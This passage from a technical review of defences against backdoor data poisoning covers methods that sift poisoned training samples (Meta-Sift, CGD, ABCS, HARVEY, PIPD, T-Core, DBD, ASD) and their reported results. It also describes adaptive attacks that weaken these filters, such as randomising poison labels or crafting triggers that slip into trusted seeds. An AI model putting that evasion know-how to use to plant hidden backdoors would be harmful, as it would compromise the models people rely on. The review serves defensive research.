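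The inspectors caught 91.7 percent of pictures with only a wrong label and about 89 percent of those with both a wrong label and a trigger. When the attack changed the picture but left the label correct, they missed more than 86 percent of these pictures. Marking a tenth of the pictures at random would have missed 90 percent. The inspectors also rejected 9.1 percent of the clean pictures.

At these rates, a set with wrong labels and triggers would keep about 11 poisoned and 818 clean pictures, a poison rate of 1.3 percent, which is above the 0.8 percent at which I-BAU failed. With correct labels, the poison rate after inspection would be about 9.5 percent, barely below the original 10. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and inspectors might do better with larger ones.

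### Meta-Sift: searching for the worst split

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean data should predict poisoned labels badly. If someone split the training set into its clean and poisoned parts and trained on the clean part, the loss on the other part would be high. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split with the highest such loss. For a training set $D$ and a candidate clean part $B$, it seeks

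$$B^* = \arg\max_B \sum_{z \in D\setminus B} \ell(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} \ell(\theta, z).$$

The expression on the right represents training a model $\theta$ on $B$, and the one on the left is that model's total loss on the remaining samples. $B$ must contain the same number of pictures from every class and at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest poison rate the defender considers possible. A defender who assumes only that most samples are clean can set $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

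Training a model for every possible split would take forever, so Meta-Sift gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed side:

1. Train a model on the whole set for one pass, with equal weights.
2. Take a batch of pictures and let a small second network turn each picture's loss into a weight. Make a trial update of the model with these weights.
3. Check the losses after the trial update, and adjust the small network so that the pictures with low weights are the ones with high losses.
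4. Make the real update with the new weights, and continue until the model has seen every picture.
5. Repeat the procedure with different random seeds. Show each resulting model randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the pictures, average the weights, and take the highest-weighted pictures from each class.

The short training in the fourth step leaves most pictures with high weights, as the size condition requires. It probably also helps by giving the model little time to learn the backdoor. The random copies in the last step rely on the same idea as the rotation test, that a clean picture should keep its high weight after small changes.

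Meta-Sift selected 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 under each of twelve attacks, and none of the selected pictures were poisoned. It did equally well under nine attacks on three ten-class portions of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. Selection took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, while several older methods first needed a fully trained model, and training that model alone took 5,411 seconds. The detector that had failed after one poisoned sample caught 88.5 percent of BadNets poison when it used a Meta-Sift selection as its base set, compared with 89.3 percent for a truly clean base set and 44.9 percent for a random selection.

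A thousand pictures, or 2 percent of CIFAR-10, are enough to guide a detector or a repair, but a model trained on them alone would be poor. Larger selections are less dependable. On GTSRB, Meta-Sift could separate BadNets poison almost perfectly and select about 4,000 clean pictures under targeted label flipping. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 pictures, or 5 percent of the set. A defender who wants a much larger reliable subset needs a different signal.

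### Two models with opposite blind spots

One way to avoid reading the loss in the wrong direction is to use both kinds of model at once. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines a model trained on the suspicious data with CLIP, a public model that learned to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify pictures by comparing them with the class names, without any training on the defender's data.

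Their method, CGD, computes two scores for each picture:

$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad S_{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x).$$

Xu and colleagues call these entropy scores, but both are ordinary cross-entropy losses for the given label. A high CLIP score suggests that the label does not match the picture, as in a dirty-label attack. A low score from the other model after five passes of training suggests an easily learned trigger, as in a clean-label attack. CGD ranks the pictures by each score and forms the clean part by excluding those with the highest CLIP scores and those with the lowest scores from the other model. The most suspicious pictures form a triggered part, and some pictures belong to neither part.

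The clean part holds around 70 percent of the training set. The paper is inconsistent about the order of its two cut-offs, 10 and 20 percent, but only discarding 20 percent at each end fits this size. That keeps between 60 and 80 percent of the data, while discarding 10 percent at each end would keep at least 80 percent.

Each score works against attacks that the other handles poorly. When CGD used only CLIP to split CIFAR-10, the final ASR for clean-label attacks averaged 46.4 percent. When it used only the suspicious model, that average fell to 1.3 percent, but attacks with varying or hard-to-see triggers, such as WaNet and the input-aware attack, averaged 57.7 percent. With both, the average over all four groups of attacks was 0.1 percent.

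The full tests covered eleven attacks, mostly at a 5 percent poisoning rate. Average ASR was 0.2 percent on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100, 1.0 on GTSRB and 0.1 on a portion of ImageNet. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.2 percent, compared with 91.7 without a defence. Splitting the data and repairing the model took less than three minutes after the suspicious model was trained.

Xu and colleagues do not report the poison rate of the clean part, and it cannot be inferred from these results. Most of the improvement came from the repair, which also makes the model unlearn the triggered part and imitate CLIP's predictions on it. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on the clean part alone left an average ASR of 86.3 percent. That could happen even with a perfectly clean selection, because training on pictures without the trigger does little to make the model forget it. Chen and colleagues saw the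 same thing when they retrained a backdoored model only on their clean group.

There is indirect evidence that CGD's clean part still contains poison from one attack, GCB, which changes only labels. I-BAU lowered GCB's ASR to 12.8 percent when it had truly clean pictures amounting to 5 percent of the training set, but ASR was 86.4 percent when it used CGD's much larger clean part. I-BAU's sensitivity to a few poisoned pictures could explain this failure, but ANP, which removes suspicious neurons from the model, lowered GCB's ASR to zero with the same CGD data.

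CGD also depends on CLIP recognizing the images in the dataset at least somewhat accurately. CGD worked in most tests on 17 datasets, but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP classified only 13.4 percent of images correctly, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. BPP, an attack with varying triggers, still succeeded every time. Using a different version of CLIP, with 38.8 percent accuracy, reduced the attack's success rate to 2.6 percent. CLIP itself may also have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues planted backdoors in three variants of CLIP, and none passed to the repaired model, but they tried only the simple BadNets trigger, which the other score can detect.

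### Keeping the pictures that the model is unsure about

The 2026 method of Zhao and Wressnegger, ABCS, needs no outside model and selects a much larger set than Meta-Sift. Its name stands for anti-backdoor coreset selection, a coreset being a smaller set that can replace the full one in training. The method ignores the given labels when it scores pictures. It measures how undecided the model is, using the entropy of its prediction:

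$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. If the model has learned the trigger, its predictions have low entropy on poisoned pictures and easy clean ones, and higher entropy on hard clean ones. Selecting high-entropy pictures therefore keeps many of the hard clean pictures that a loss filter would throw away, but drops many of the easy ones.

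A single measurement is unreliable. Entropy fluctuates from one pass to the next, and late in training the model becomes certain about nearly everything, so the gap between clean and poisoned pictures shrinks. ABCS rescales the entropies in each pass to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over $T$ passes:

$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x) - \min H_t}{\max H_t - \min H_t}.$$

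The procedure begins with ten passes of ordinary training. ABCS also uses these passes to set the size of the selection, which is the number of pictures whose average entropy exceeds the mean for correctly classified pictures. Excluding misclassified pictures from that mean matters on difficult data. When they were included on Tiny-ImageNet, the selection shrank from 82 to 49 percent of the set, and clean accuracy fell from 61 to 39 percent.

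In each of the next forty passes, the model first trains on everything and then partly unlearns the pictures with above-average entropy. It unlearns them by training on softened labels, which with ten classes assign a probability of 0.19 to the given label and 0.09 to each of the others. The model's confidence falls on clean hard samples but stays high on poisoned ones, which widens the entropy gap between the two. ABCS then adds the new entropies to the running score. After the last pass, it trains a new model from scratch on the highest-scoring pictures.

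The tests on CIFAR-10 used 5 percent poison. They included the five standard attacks and three others. ISSBA hides a different trigger in each picture, LF uses a smooth trigger that is hard to see, and A-Blend puts only pieces of a blended trigger in each training picture.

| Attack | Share of the data selected | Poison rate of the selection | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 54.5% | 0.00% | 1.0% |
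| Blend | 53.9% | 0.00% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label (CLB) | 54.5% | 0.00% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware | 54.9% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 57.8% | 0.20% | 0.9% |
| ISSBA | 54.0% | 0.00% | 1.2% |
| LF | 54.9% | 0.19% | 3.0% |
| A-Blend | 56.0% | 0.54% | 5.7% |

ASR averaged 1.8 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for HARVEY and 28.7 percent for DBD in the same tests. The A-Blend selection still contained about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures. That is many more than the rotation test usually lets through, but the selection was also almost three times as large.

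On GTSRB, average clean accuracy was 97.8 percent, almost the same as without a defence, and A-Blend was again the hardest attack, with an ASR of 7.9 percent. The method also works on text. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. ASR was 4.9 percent when the trigger was a rare word and 12.7 percent when it was a particular sentence structure. The latter was slightly worse than the 10.0 percent achieved by SEEP, a defence made for text.

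ABCS relies on the model's predictions becoming certain sooner for poisoned data than for clean data. An attacker can slow this down, for example by giving some of the poisoned pictures random labels instead of the target label, so that the trigger no longer predicts a single class. With a tenth of the labels randomised, the input-aware attack had an ASR of 98.8 percent without a defence and 5.7 percent with ABCS. With half of them randomised, the ASR was 71.3 percent without a defence and 30.0 percent with ABCS. The additional randomisation therefore reduced the undefended success rate by more than a quarter, but made the attack about five times as successful against ABCS.

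## Second stage: sorting the unreliable samples again

A defender can use the first split to train a better detector and sort the unreliable samples again. Samples that the new detector clears go back into the training set with their original labels. The clean ones are then as useful as any other clean data, but the model can still learn the trigger from any poisoned samples the detector misses.

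### Learning the backdoor on purpose

HARVEY, the 2025 method of Zhao and Wressnegger, trains a model to have as strong a backdoor as possible, then uses it to find the poison. Its score is the reverse cross-entropy, the second term of the symmetric cross-entropy that DBD uses. With $C$ as the finite stand-in for $-\log 0$, and $p_y$ as the probability that the model gives the picture's label,

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1 - p_y).$$

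This loss always lies between 0 and $C$, and HARVEY cuts at $C/2$. A sample is therefore suspicious if the backdoored model gives its label a probability above one half. The procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary model on the whole set for 20 passes. Put the half of the data with the lowest loss in a suspicious set and the other half in a benign set, then discard the model.
2. Start a new reference model and train it on the suspicious half for ten passes. The loss is ABL's, with a floor of only 0.01, which limits how closely the model fits the clean pictures in that half. Then make one pass over the benign set in the opposite direction, raising the loss on every picture that the model still assigns to its given label.
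3. Score the whole training set with the reference model and split it again at $C/2$. The half of the suspicious samples with the lowest loss becomes the next training set, plus a few samples from any class that has almost disappeared. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds.
4. Score the last suspicious set with the reference model from the first round, and return the samples above $C/2$ to the benign set.
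5. Train the final model from scratch on the benign set.

A model that has learned the main task makes a poor detector because hard clean samples and poisoned ones both have high losses. A model that has learned only the trigger gives a low probability to the labels of nearly all clean samples, so the losses of the hard ones no longer overlap with those of the poisoned ones. The trigger is also easier to learn than ten classes of objects, so even a small network can learn it. With such a network on CIFAR-10, HARVEY caught an average of 99.7 percent of the poison, compared with 66 percent for DBD and 39 percent for the rotation test. But HARVEY also re-sorts the data twenty times, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of reference model.

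Unlearning the benign set is essential because the reference model otherwise also learns some of the main task and flags clean pictures. Without this step, clean accuracy in four attacks dropped from about 93 percent to between 81 and 88 percent, and the attack success rate for WaNet rose from 1.2 to 8.1 percent.

After many rounds, the reference model also gives the target label a high probability on clean pictures of the target class, so most of them are still in the suspicious set before step 4. The first-round model can recover them because it has learned the backdoor but still distinguishes these pictures from poisoned ones. When Zhao and Wressnegger used a model from a later round for this step, they recovered fewer clean pictures and accuracy fell.

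They also credit part of HARVEY's success to the reverse cross-entropy. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy and a threshold of 5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 to 9.5 points. That test measures the effect of the threshold more than that of the loss. Both losses rank the pictures in the same order, but a cross-entropy threshold of 5 rejects every picture whose label has a probability above 0.7 percent, whereas HARVEY's cutoff is 50 percent. Ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold of $\log 2$, about 0.69, would give exactly HARVEY's split. The practical advantage of the reverse cross-entropy is its fixed range, which makes it easier to choose a sensible threshold without tuning.

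On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, HARVEY reached 93.8 percent accuracy, nearly the same as the 93.9 percent from ordinary training. It took 57 minutes, about twice as long as ordinary training but far less than DBD, which took more than 19 hours.

### Starting from the most extreme losses

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) presents PIPD, a method that uses examples of both poisoned and clean data, whereas HARVEY needs only poisoned examples. PIPD examines the model's channels. Each layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of feature. In a backdoored model, some channels respond strongly to the trigger.

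PIPD first trains a model with ABL's loss. It takes the 1 percent of samples with the lowest loss as examples of poison and the 20 percent with the highest loss as examples of clean data. Nearly four fifths of the set remains undecided. For each channel $i$, PIPD then computes

$$d_i = \max_{x \in P} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i),$$

where $P$ is the set of poisoned examples, $f_i(x)$ is the channel's response to picture $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to the clean examples. A large $d_i$ means that at least one poisoned example drives the channel far outside its normal range. PIPD picks the channels with the largest $d_i$ in each layer and adds up every training picture's responses in them. It then divides these sums into two groups at the most natural gap.

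The group with the lower sums joins the clean examples, and the process repeats for eight rounds. With more clean examples, the estimates of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ improve, so PIPD can choose channels that separate the two groups better. The poisoned examples stay the same throughout. Finally, PIPD trains the model on the clean group and makes it unlearn any isolated pictures for which it still predicts the attacker's label. PIPD's low ASR is therefore partly due to unlearning.

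Clean pictures mistakenly included among the poisoned examples do surprisingly little harm. Chen and colleagues filled up to 80 percent of that set with clean pictures, and PIPD still caught at least 99.6 percent of the poison from each of five attacks, while wrongly rejecting at most 0.6 percent of the clean pictures. Because the formula uses the maximum, a few truly poisoned examples are enough to expose a channel. However, Chen and colleagues chose the clean pictures for this test at random. A loss filter's mistakes are not random, and the clean pictures it labels as poison may resemble each other in ways that cause errors in the next step.

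PIPD also assumes the defender knows the set is poisoned. Its last step always produces two groups, so it would isolate some pictures even from a clean set.

### Growing a small trusted core

A defender can also start by identifying clean samples. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies users who download an encoder, a network that someone else has trained to turn pictures into features, and train mainly a small classifier on top of it. In this setting, poison is not reliably easier to learn than clean data. The classifier learned BadNets poison about as fast as clean pictures and Blend poison more slowly. In both attacks, none of the 1,960 lowest-loss pictures that ABL isolated from GTSRB were poisoned.

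Their method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping or T-Core, therefore begins with a few samples that are very likely to be clean and expands from there:

1. In every class, cluster the pictures by their features in several layers of the network, and keep those that fall in the largest cluster each time. Among these, choose the pictures whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer. These seeds make up 1 percent of the class.
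2. Train a classifier on the seeds with random wrong labels and, at the same time, on the remaining data with the given labels. The wrong labels keep it from learning the ordinary task, but it can still learn the trigger. Add the pictures with the highest loss to the trusted pool and repeat until the pool holds a tenth or a fifth of the data.
3. Train a new classifier on the pool alone, and add the pictures with the lowest loss. Take a fixed share of each class at first, and later a share of the whole remainder.
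4. For the hard pictures that are left, briefly train a copy of the classifier on everything outside the pool. Add the pictures whose loss falls least, a variant of ASD's meta-split. Stop when the pool holds 90 percent of the data.

In step 2, T-Core treats high-loss samples as clean because the classifier has learned the trigger but not the task. Step 3 reverses this rule and treats low-loss samples as clean, because the new classifier has learned the task but, if the pool is clean, not the trigger. T-Core also resets encoder channels that may carry their own backdoor, which is a separate problem from poisoned training data.

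The seeds were free of poison in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poison rate. Step 2 becomes less reliable as the pool grows. On CIFAR-10, a pool of 5,000 pictures contained at most two poisoned ones in each of seven attacks, but a pool of 25,000 contained between 4 and 387. The result was worse on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training pictures. Under BadNets, a pool with half the data contained 82 of the 125 poisoned pictures, while random selection would have picked about 62. These results are a good reason to switch to another signal early.

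### Clustering each class

The continual-learning method of Lin and colleagues, which relabels suspicious samples before returning them, does the first sort in a simpler way. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks and cannot go back to the data from earlier ones. For instance, CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks of ten classes each. The method uses a large network with fixed weights to extract features and gives each task its own small "expert" network.

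For each class, the method divides the pictures into two clusters by their features. It marks the more compact cluster as suspicious, because pictures with the same trigger should resemble each other more than ordinary pictures do. The method leaves a class whole if the smaller cluster holds more than 35 percent of its pictures and the class is not unusually large. This rule protects some clean classes but not all. If a clean class has a large compact cluster and a small scattered one, the method marks most of the class as suspicious, and recovering those pictures could make a big difference.

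The recovery check compares the directions in which samples would push the model's weights, known as gradients. For the weights $w_y$ that the final layer uses for class $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{w_y}\ell = (p_y - 1)\,h,$$

where $h$ is the list of features entering that layer. The factor $p_y - 1$ is negative for every sample, so the angle between two such gradients is the same as the angle between the two lists of features. The check is therefore a comparison of features in another form.

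### How well the second sort works

The table gives results from each method's own experiments. The shares of clean samples that HARVEY and T-Core wrongly rejected are calculated from the reported counts and precision. Figures in brackets are for training without a defense.

| Method and test | Poison rate | Poison caught | Clean samples wrongly rejected | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
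| HARVEY, CIFAR-10, six attacks | 10% (clean-label: 5%) | 98.5–100% | 3.4–8.8% | 93.5% (93.8%) | 0.8% |
| HARVEY, Tiny-ImageNet, six attacks | 10% (clean-label: 0.5%) | 99.0–100% | up to 1.3% | 57.1% (57.0%) | 0.1% |
| PIPD, CIFAR-10 | 5% for most attacks | 99.95% | 0.06% | 94.5% (94.0%) | 0.4% |
| T-Core, CIFAR-10, two attacks | 2–2.5% | 99–100% | about 8% | 87.3% (84.8%) | 2.5–5.9% |
| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-100, BadNets | 5% | not reported | not reported | 91.2% (89.9%) | 0.1% |

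The accuracies can't be compared across rows because the networks differ. T-Core beats undefended training by more than two points partly because it retrains some of the encoder, while the undefended user trains only the classifier. PIPD's sorting figures cover seven attacks, while its accuracy and ASR figures cover nine. On a subset of ImageNet, PIPD reached 85.9 percent accuracy and 0.1 percent ASR over four attacks.

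PIPD has the best figures, but new methods tend to do well against attacks their inventors chose. HARVEY's ASR in the table is below 1 percent, far lower than the 15.3 percent it averaged in the later ABCS tests. Its ASR of zero against the clean-label attack on Tiny-ImageNet was to be expected and is weak evidence that the method works. That attack altered every picture of the target class, and HARVEY removed 99 percent of them, which left the model almost nothing from which to learn the class.

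### Switching recovery off

Few experiments compare a full method with the same method without its recovery step. Zhang and colleagues came closest with T-Core, when they stopped the growth of the pool at different sizes. They used two attacks, Blend and SIG, the second of which is a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to pictures. The CIFAR-10 training set contained 1,250 poisoned pictures for Blend and 1,000 for SIG.

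| Share of data in the pool | Blend: poisoned pictures | Blend: clean accuracy | Blend: ASR | SIG: poisoned pictures | SIG: clean accuracy | SIG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 77.1% | 1.6% | 0 | 76.2% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0 | 80.6% | 2.3% | 0 | 79.4% | 2.1% |
| 85% | 5 | 82.3% | 3.7% | 0 | 81.1% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 13 | 87.4% | 5.9% | 0 | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 88 | 86.6% | 79.4% | 9 | 87.6% | 3.1% |
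| 97% | 568 | 85.5% | 71.5% | 65 | 85.1% | 12.5% |

Growing the pool from 70 to 90 percent of the data raised clean accuracy by 10 or 11 points for both attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by about four points for Blend and one point for SIG. Growing the pool further to 95 percent barely raised accuracy for SIG and slightly lowered it for Blend, while Blend's ASR jumped from 6 to 79 percent.

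In PIPD, more rounds improved both ASR and clean accuracy. For Blend, ASR fell from 98.7 percent after one round to 0.7 percent after three, and clean accuracy rose from 93.3 to 94.1 percent. For BadNets, two rounds were enough to reduce ASR from 99.8 to 0.5 percent. This does not contradict the T-Core results, because T-Core keeps adding samples to a pool that was clean to begin with, whereas each PIPD round sorts the whole set again with better-chosen channels and can also catch poison that the previous round missed.

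Lin and colleagues tested recovery twice on CIFAR-100 with BadNets and got different results. In the first test, adding relabelled samples raised clean accuracy from 61.8 to 90.7 percent and ASR from 1.2 to 1.5 percent. In the second, which averaged three runs, accuracy was 91.4 percent without relabelling and 91.2 percent with it, while ASR was 0.14 percent without it and 0.08 percent with it. Those differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The first test chose among the experts by their confidence, while the full method chooses by distance to class averages, which may explain part of the gap. The second test is better evidence because it was repeated, and it shows no measurable benefit from recovery. Accepting samples too readily did harm in a separate test on CIFAR-10, where loosening the gradient check from 0.3 to 0.7 raised ASR from about zero to 2.7 percent and slightly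 lowered accuracy.

Zhao and Wressnegger report low accuracy for HARVEY without the rescue step, but they don't give the attack success rate (ASR) for that case. It would be hard to interpret. A model trained on few images of the target class will rarely predict that class, so its ASR would be low even if a fair amount of poison remained.

### How an early mistake grows

In T-Core, a picture that enters the pool never leaves it. If a poisoned picture gets in, the next classifier trains on it and learns a little of the trigger. Other poisoned pictures then have a lower loss, and low loss is the criterion for entering the pool.

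A simple model shows why the outcome can change so abruptly. Suppose that $m$ poisoned pictures enter the pool by mistake and that each newly admitted one leads to $r$ more in the next round. If $r$ is below 1, the total approaches

$$m + mr + mr^2 + \dots = \frac{m}{1-r}.$$

Ten mistakes eventually grow to a total of 20 if $r = 0.5$, but to 150 after three more rounds if $r = 2$. In practice, $r$ rises as the classifier learns the trigger and as easy clean pictures run out.

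Both effects probably contributed to the Blend results. As the pool grew from 95 to 97 percent of the data, T-Core added about 1,000 pictures, nearly half of them poisoned. A perfect sorter could have avoided this, since only 2.5 percent of the data was poisoned. With 10 percent poison, a 90 percent pool could exclude all the poison only if it contained every clean picture. A fixed stopping point is therefore safe only if the poison rate is well below the share left out, and the defender does not know the poison rate.

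Mistakes among the seeds are the most dangerous because they influence every later round. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack against their own seed selection, using a trigger that makes the network's internal representation of a picture resemble that of typical members of the target class. At four increasing trigger strengths, the number of poisoned seeds was 0, 1, 4 and 38, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.7, 13.4, 21.5 and 92.5 percent. The stronger triggers may also have been easier to learn, so the poisoned seeds may not account for the whole increase in ASR.

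Growing the pool too quickly has a similar effect. When T-Core added 1 percent of each class per step, and later 2 percent of the remainder, Blend's ASR was 4.5 percent. With steps of 5 and 10 percent, the ASR was 44.2 percent and clean accuracy was six points lower. Taking a fixed share of every class is especially risky because the target class contains all the poisoned pictures and may run out of easy clean ones first.

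HARVEY scores every sample again in each round, so it can reverse a mistake, but its training tends to reinforce earlier decisions. The reference model learns the clean pictures in the suspicious set, which lowers their loss and keeps them in that set. It unlearns the poisoned pictures in the benign set, which raises their loss and makes them look clean. Zhao and Wressnegger use weak unlearning and train each round only on the most suspicious half, which limits both effects. When they raised the floor in the loss from 0.01 to 0.02, the model learned the varying triggers of WaNet and the input-aware attack less well. The unlearning step then pushed some of those poisoned pictures into the benign set, especially for the input-aware attack.

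An attacker could try to cause such an error deliberately. Zhao and Wressnegger replaced part of the training set with copies of a single clean picture, which a model learns as easily as a trigger. HARVEY then rejected more clean pictures, and accuracy fell to between 88 and 92 percent, partly because the copies had displaced real data. ASR stayed at or below 2.6 percent in all twelve tests.

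## Second stage: training on unreliable samples without their labels

A poisoned sample that a second detector misses returns to the training set with the attacker's label. The defender can avoid this by keeping the unreliable part's images but discarding their labels. The model then learns labels only from the reliable part and predicts them for the rest.

The stop sign with the yellow square still shows a red octagon after the label "speed limit" is removed, so a model that has learned stop signs from the reliable part will probably guess "stop". Training on that guess teaches the model a little more about stop signs, and also that the square makes no difference. Clean pictures in the unreliable part lose their correct labels too, but the model can guess many of them right.

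The argument is weaker for clean-label poison, because a correct guess restores the picture's target label. Xu and colleagues raise this objection against the whole family of methods. Much of this poison may also keep its labels, because many first stages classify pictures as reliable when their labels fit their content. The attacker's distortion partly counteracts this, because it makes the picture less typical of its class and can raise its loss.

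### Semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled samples. It was originally meant to save money, since pictures are plentiful but labelling them is expensive. *DLP* (2024), which presents another backdoor defence, lists the main families of methods. Pseudo-labelling uses the model's own predictions as training labels, consistency methods train the model to make the same prediction for altered copies of a picture, and graph-based methods spread labels between similar samples. Hybrid methods combine several of these ideas.

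With $D_r$ for the reliable part and $D_u$ for the unreliable part without its labels, the combined loss is

$$L = L_s(D_r) + \lambda\,L_u(D_u).$$

$L_s$ is the ordinary supervised loss, $L_u$ measures how far the model's predictions on the unlabelled pictures are from its guessed labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the unlabelled pictures count.

Two of the best-known defences, DBD and ASD, use a hybrid called MixMatch. It works in four steps:

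1. Average the model's predictions over several randomly altered copies of each unlabelled picture.
2. Sharpen the average, so that the likeliest class gains probability. With a temperature $T$, the guessed probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\bar q_c = \frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

3. Blend random pairs of pictures, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
4. Use cross-entropy as the loss for the labelled pictures and the squared distance $\lVert p - \bar q \rVert^2$ for the unlabelled ones.

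ASD sets $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. A guess of 60, 30 and 10 percent for three classes becomes 78, 20 and 2 percent.

A confident wrong guess can do only limited damage because the squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. ASD's $\lambda$ of 15 still gives the unlabelled pictures plenty of influence. Blending also makes a trigger fainter and pairs it with a mixed label. Gao and colleagues partly attribute ASD's resistance to attacks to MixMatch's strong alterations and guessed labels.

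### The decoupling defence

DBD, the decoupling defence of Huang and colleagues, separates learning features from learning labels. In ordinary training the network learns both at once, and it pulls all pictures with the trigger into one cluster because they share a label. DBD begins by training the feature-producing layers without any labels, for 1,000 passes in the version that Gao and colleagues tested. The method for this step, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of every picture and trains the network to give them similar features. If $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the features of the two copies of picture $i$, the loss is essentially

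$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i^+/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i \cdot z_k^+/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the pictures in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low if the copies resemble each other more than they resemble other pictures.

Huang and colleagues mapped the features learned with and without labels. Under both BadNets and a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures formed their own cluster after training with labels, but lay among pictures of their true class after training without them. The attacker's label then looks like an ordinary labelling mistake under BadNets, but not under the clean-label attack, where the label matches the true class.

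DBD then fits the final layer and splits the data by loss, as described earlier. It removes the labels from only the low-credible half, then trains the whole network on both halves with MixMatch.

Huang and colleagues also tested partial versions of the method on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Version | BadNets | Blend | Clean-label | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
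| No defence | 94.9 / 100 | 94.1 / 98.3 | 94.8 / 99.2 | 94.3 / 98.6 |
| DBD with features learned from labels | 93.7 / 100 | 93.5 / 99.9 | 90.7 / 98.5 | 81.9 / 98.4 |
| Label-free features, final layer fitted to all labels | 82.3 / 5.1 | 82.3 / 6.2 | 81.8 / 5.4 | 81.2 / 7.1 |
| Same, then final layer tuned on the reliable half | 78.9 / 4.0 | 78.8 / 3.7 | 77.4 / 1.4 | 78.5 / 5.9 |
| Full DBD | 92.4 / 1.0 | 92.2 / 1.7 | 91.5 / 0.3 | 91.2 / 0.4 |

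The defence has no effect without label-free features. The last two rows approximate a comparison of training on only the reliable samples with training on all samples. Using the low-credibility images without their labels raised accuracy by about 13 points, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell for all four attacks.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Full DBD also retrains the whole network, while the version above it adjusts only the final layer, so the extra accuracy cannot all be attributed to the unlabelled pictures. Part of the fall in ASR also comes from a fall in ordinary errors. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 2.3 percent at 78.9 percent accuracy and 0.8 percent at 92.4 percent accuracy, which would account for about half of the improvement against BadNets.

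On a subset of ImageNet, DBD kept ASR below 0.4 percent for the three dirty-label attacks, with accuracy within about one point of undefended training. Huang and colleagues designed a trigger to make poisoned pictures cluster even in features learned without labels. They let the trigger cover the entire picture and gave the attacker the whole clean dataset, but ASR under DBD was only 1.0 percent. They suspect that the trigger was fitted to one trained network and stopped working when the defender trained another from a different random start.

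### ASD: changing the split during training

DBD splits the data once. ASD, the adaptive method of Gao and colleagues, draws a new split on every pass, so that the split can improve along with the model. On CIFAR-10, where its ten known clean pictures per class, called seeds, add up to 100, it trains for 120 passes in three stages:

1. For the first 60 passes, the clean pool contains the seeds plus the pictures with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy in each class. The allowance grows by ten pictures per class every five passes, so the pool ends with only about 1,200 pictures.
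2. For the next 30 passes, the pool contains the half of the whole training set with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. For the last 30 passes, a procedure called the meta-split chooses the half.

Everything outside the pool loses its label for that pass, and MixMatch trains the model on both parts.

The defence selects pictures by class at first because the model initially finds some classes much easier than others. When Gao and colleagues ranked all pictures together from the start, the pool became unbalanced and accuracy collapsed. The defence later ignores class because quotas for each class become dangerous, for the same reason as in T-Core. If an attacker poisons 20 percent of CIFAR-10 with pictures from other classes, the target label covers 5,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned pictures. A rule that admitted half of every class would let in 7,500 of them, at least 2,500 of them poisoned,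 however well it ranked them. In the experiment, BadNets broke the defence at this poison rate when the second stage still selected by class.

#### The meta-split

By the end of the second stage, the pool is full of easy pictures, because it admits only low losses. The meta-split looks for clean hard samples among the high losses. It copies the model, trains the copy for one pass on the whole training set with the given labels, and measures how far each loss falls:

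$$r(x) = \ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta'; x, y).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model and $\theta'$ is its copy. The half of the samples with the smallest $r$ enters the pool. The copy never takes part in training.

The method relies on networks learning triggers quickly. Imagine a poisoned picture and a clean hard one that both have a loss of 3.0. One pass with the attacker's labels may be enough to teach the copy the trigger, so the poisoned picture's loss falls by 2.9, to 0.1. The hard picture needs more training, and its loss falls by only 0.1, to 2.9. An easy picture's loss might fall by 0.25, from 0.3 to 0.05, which puts it behind the hard one in the queue.

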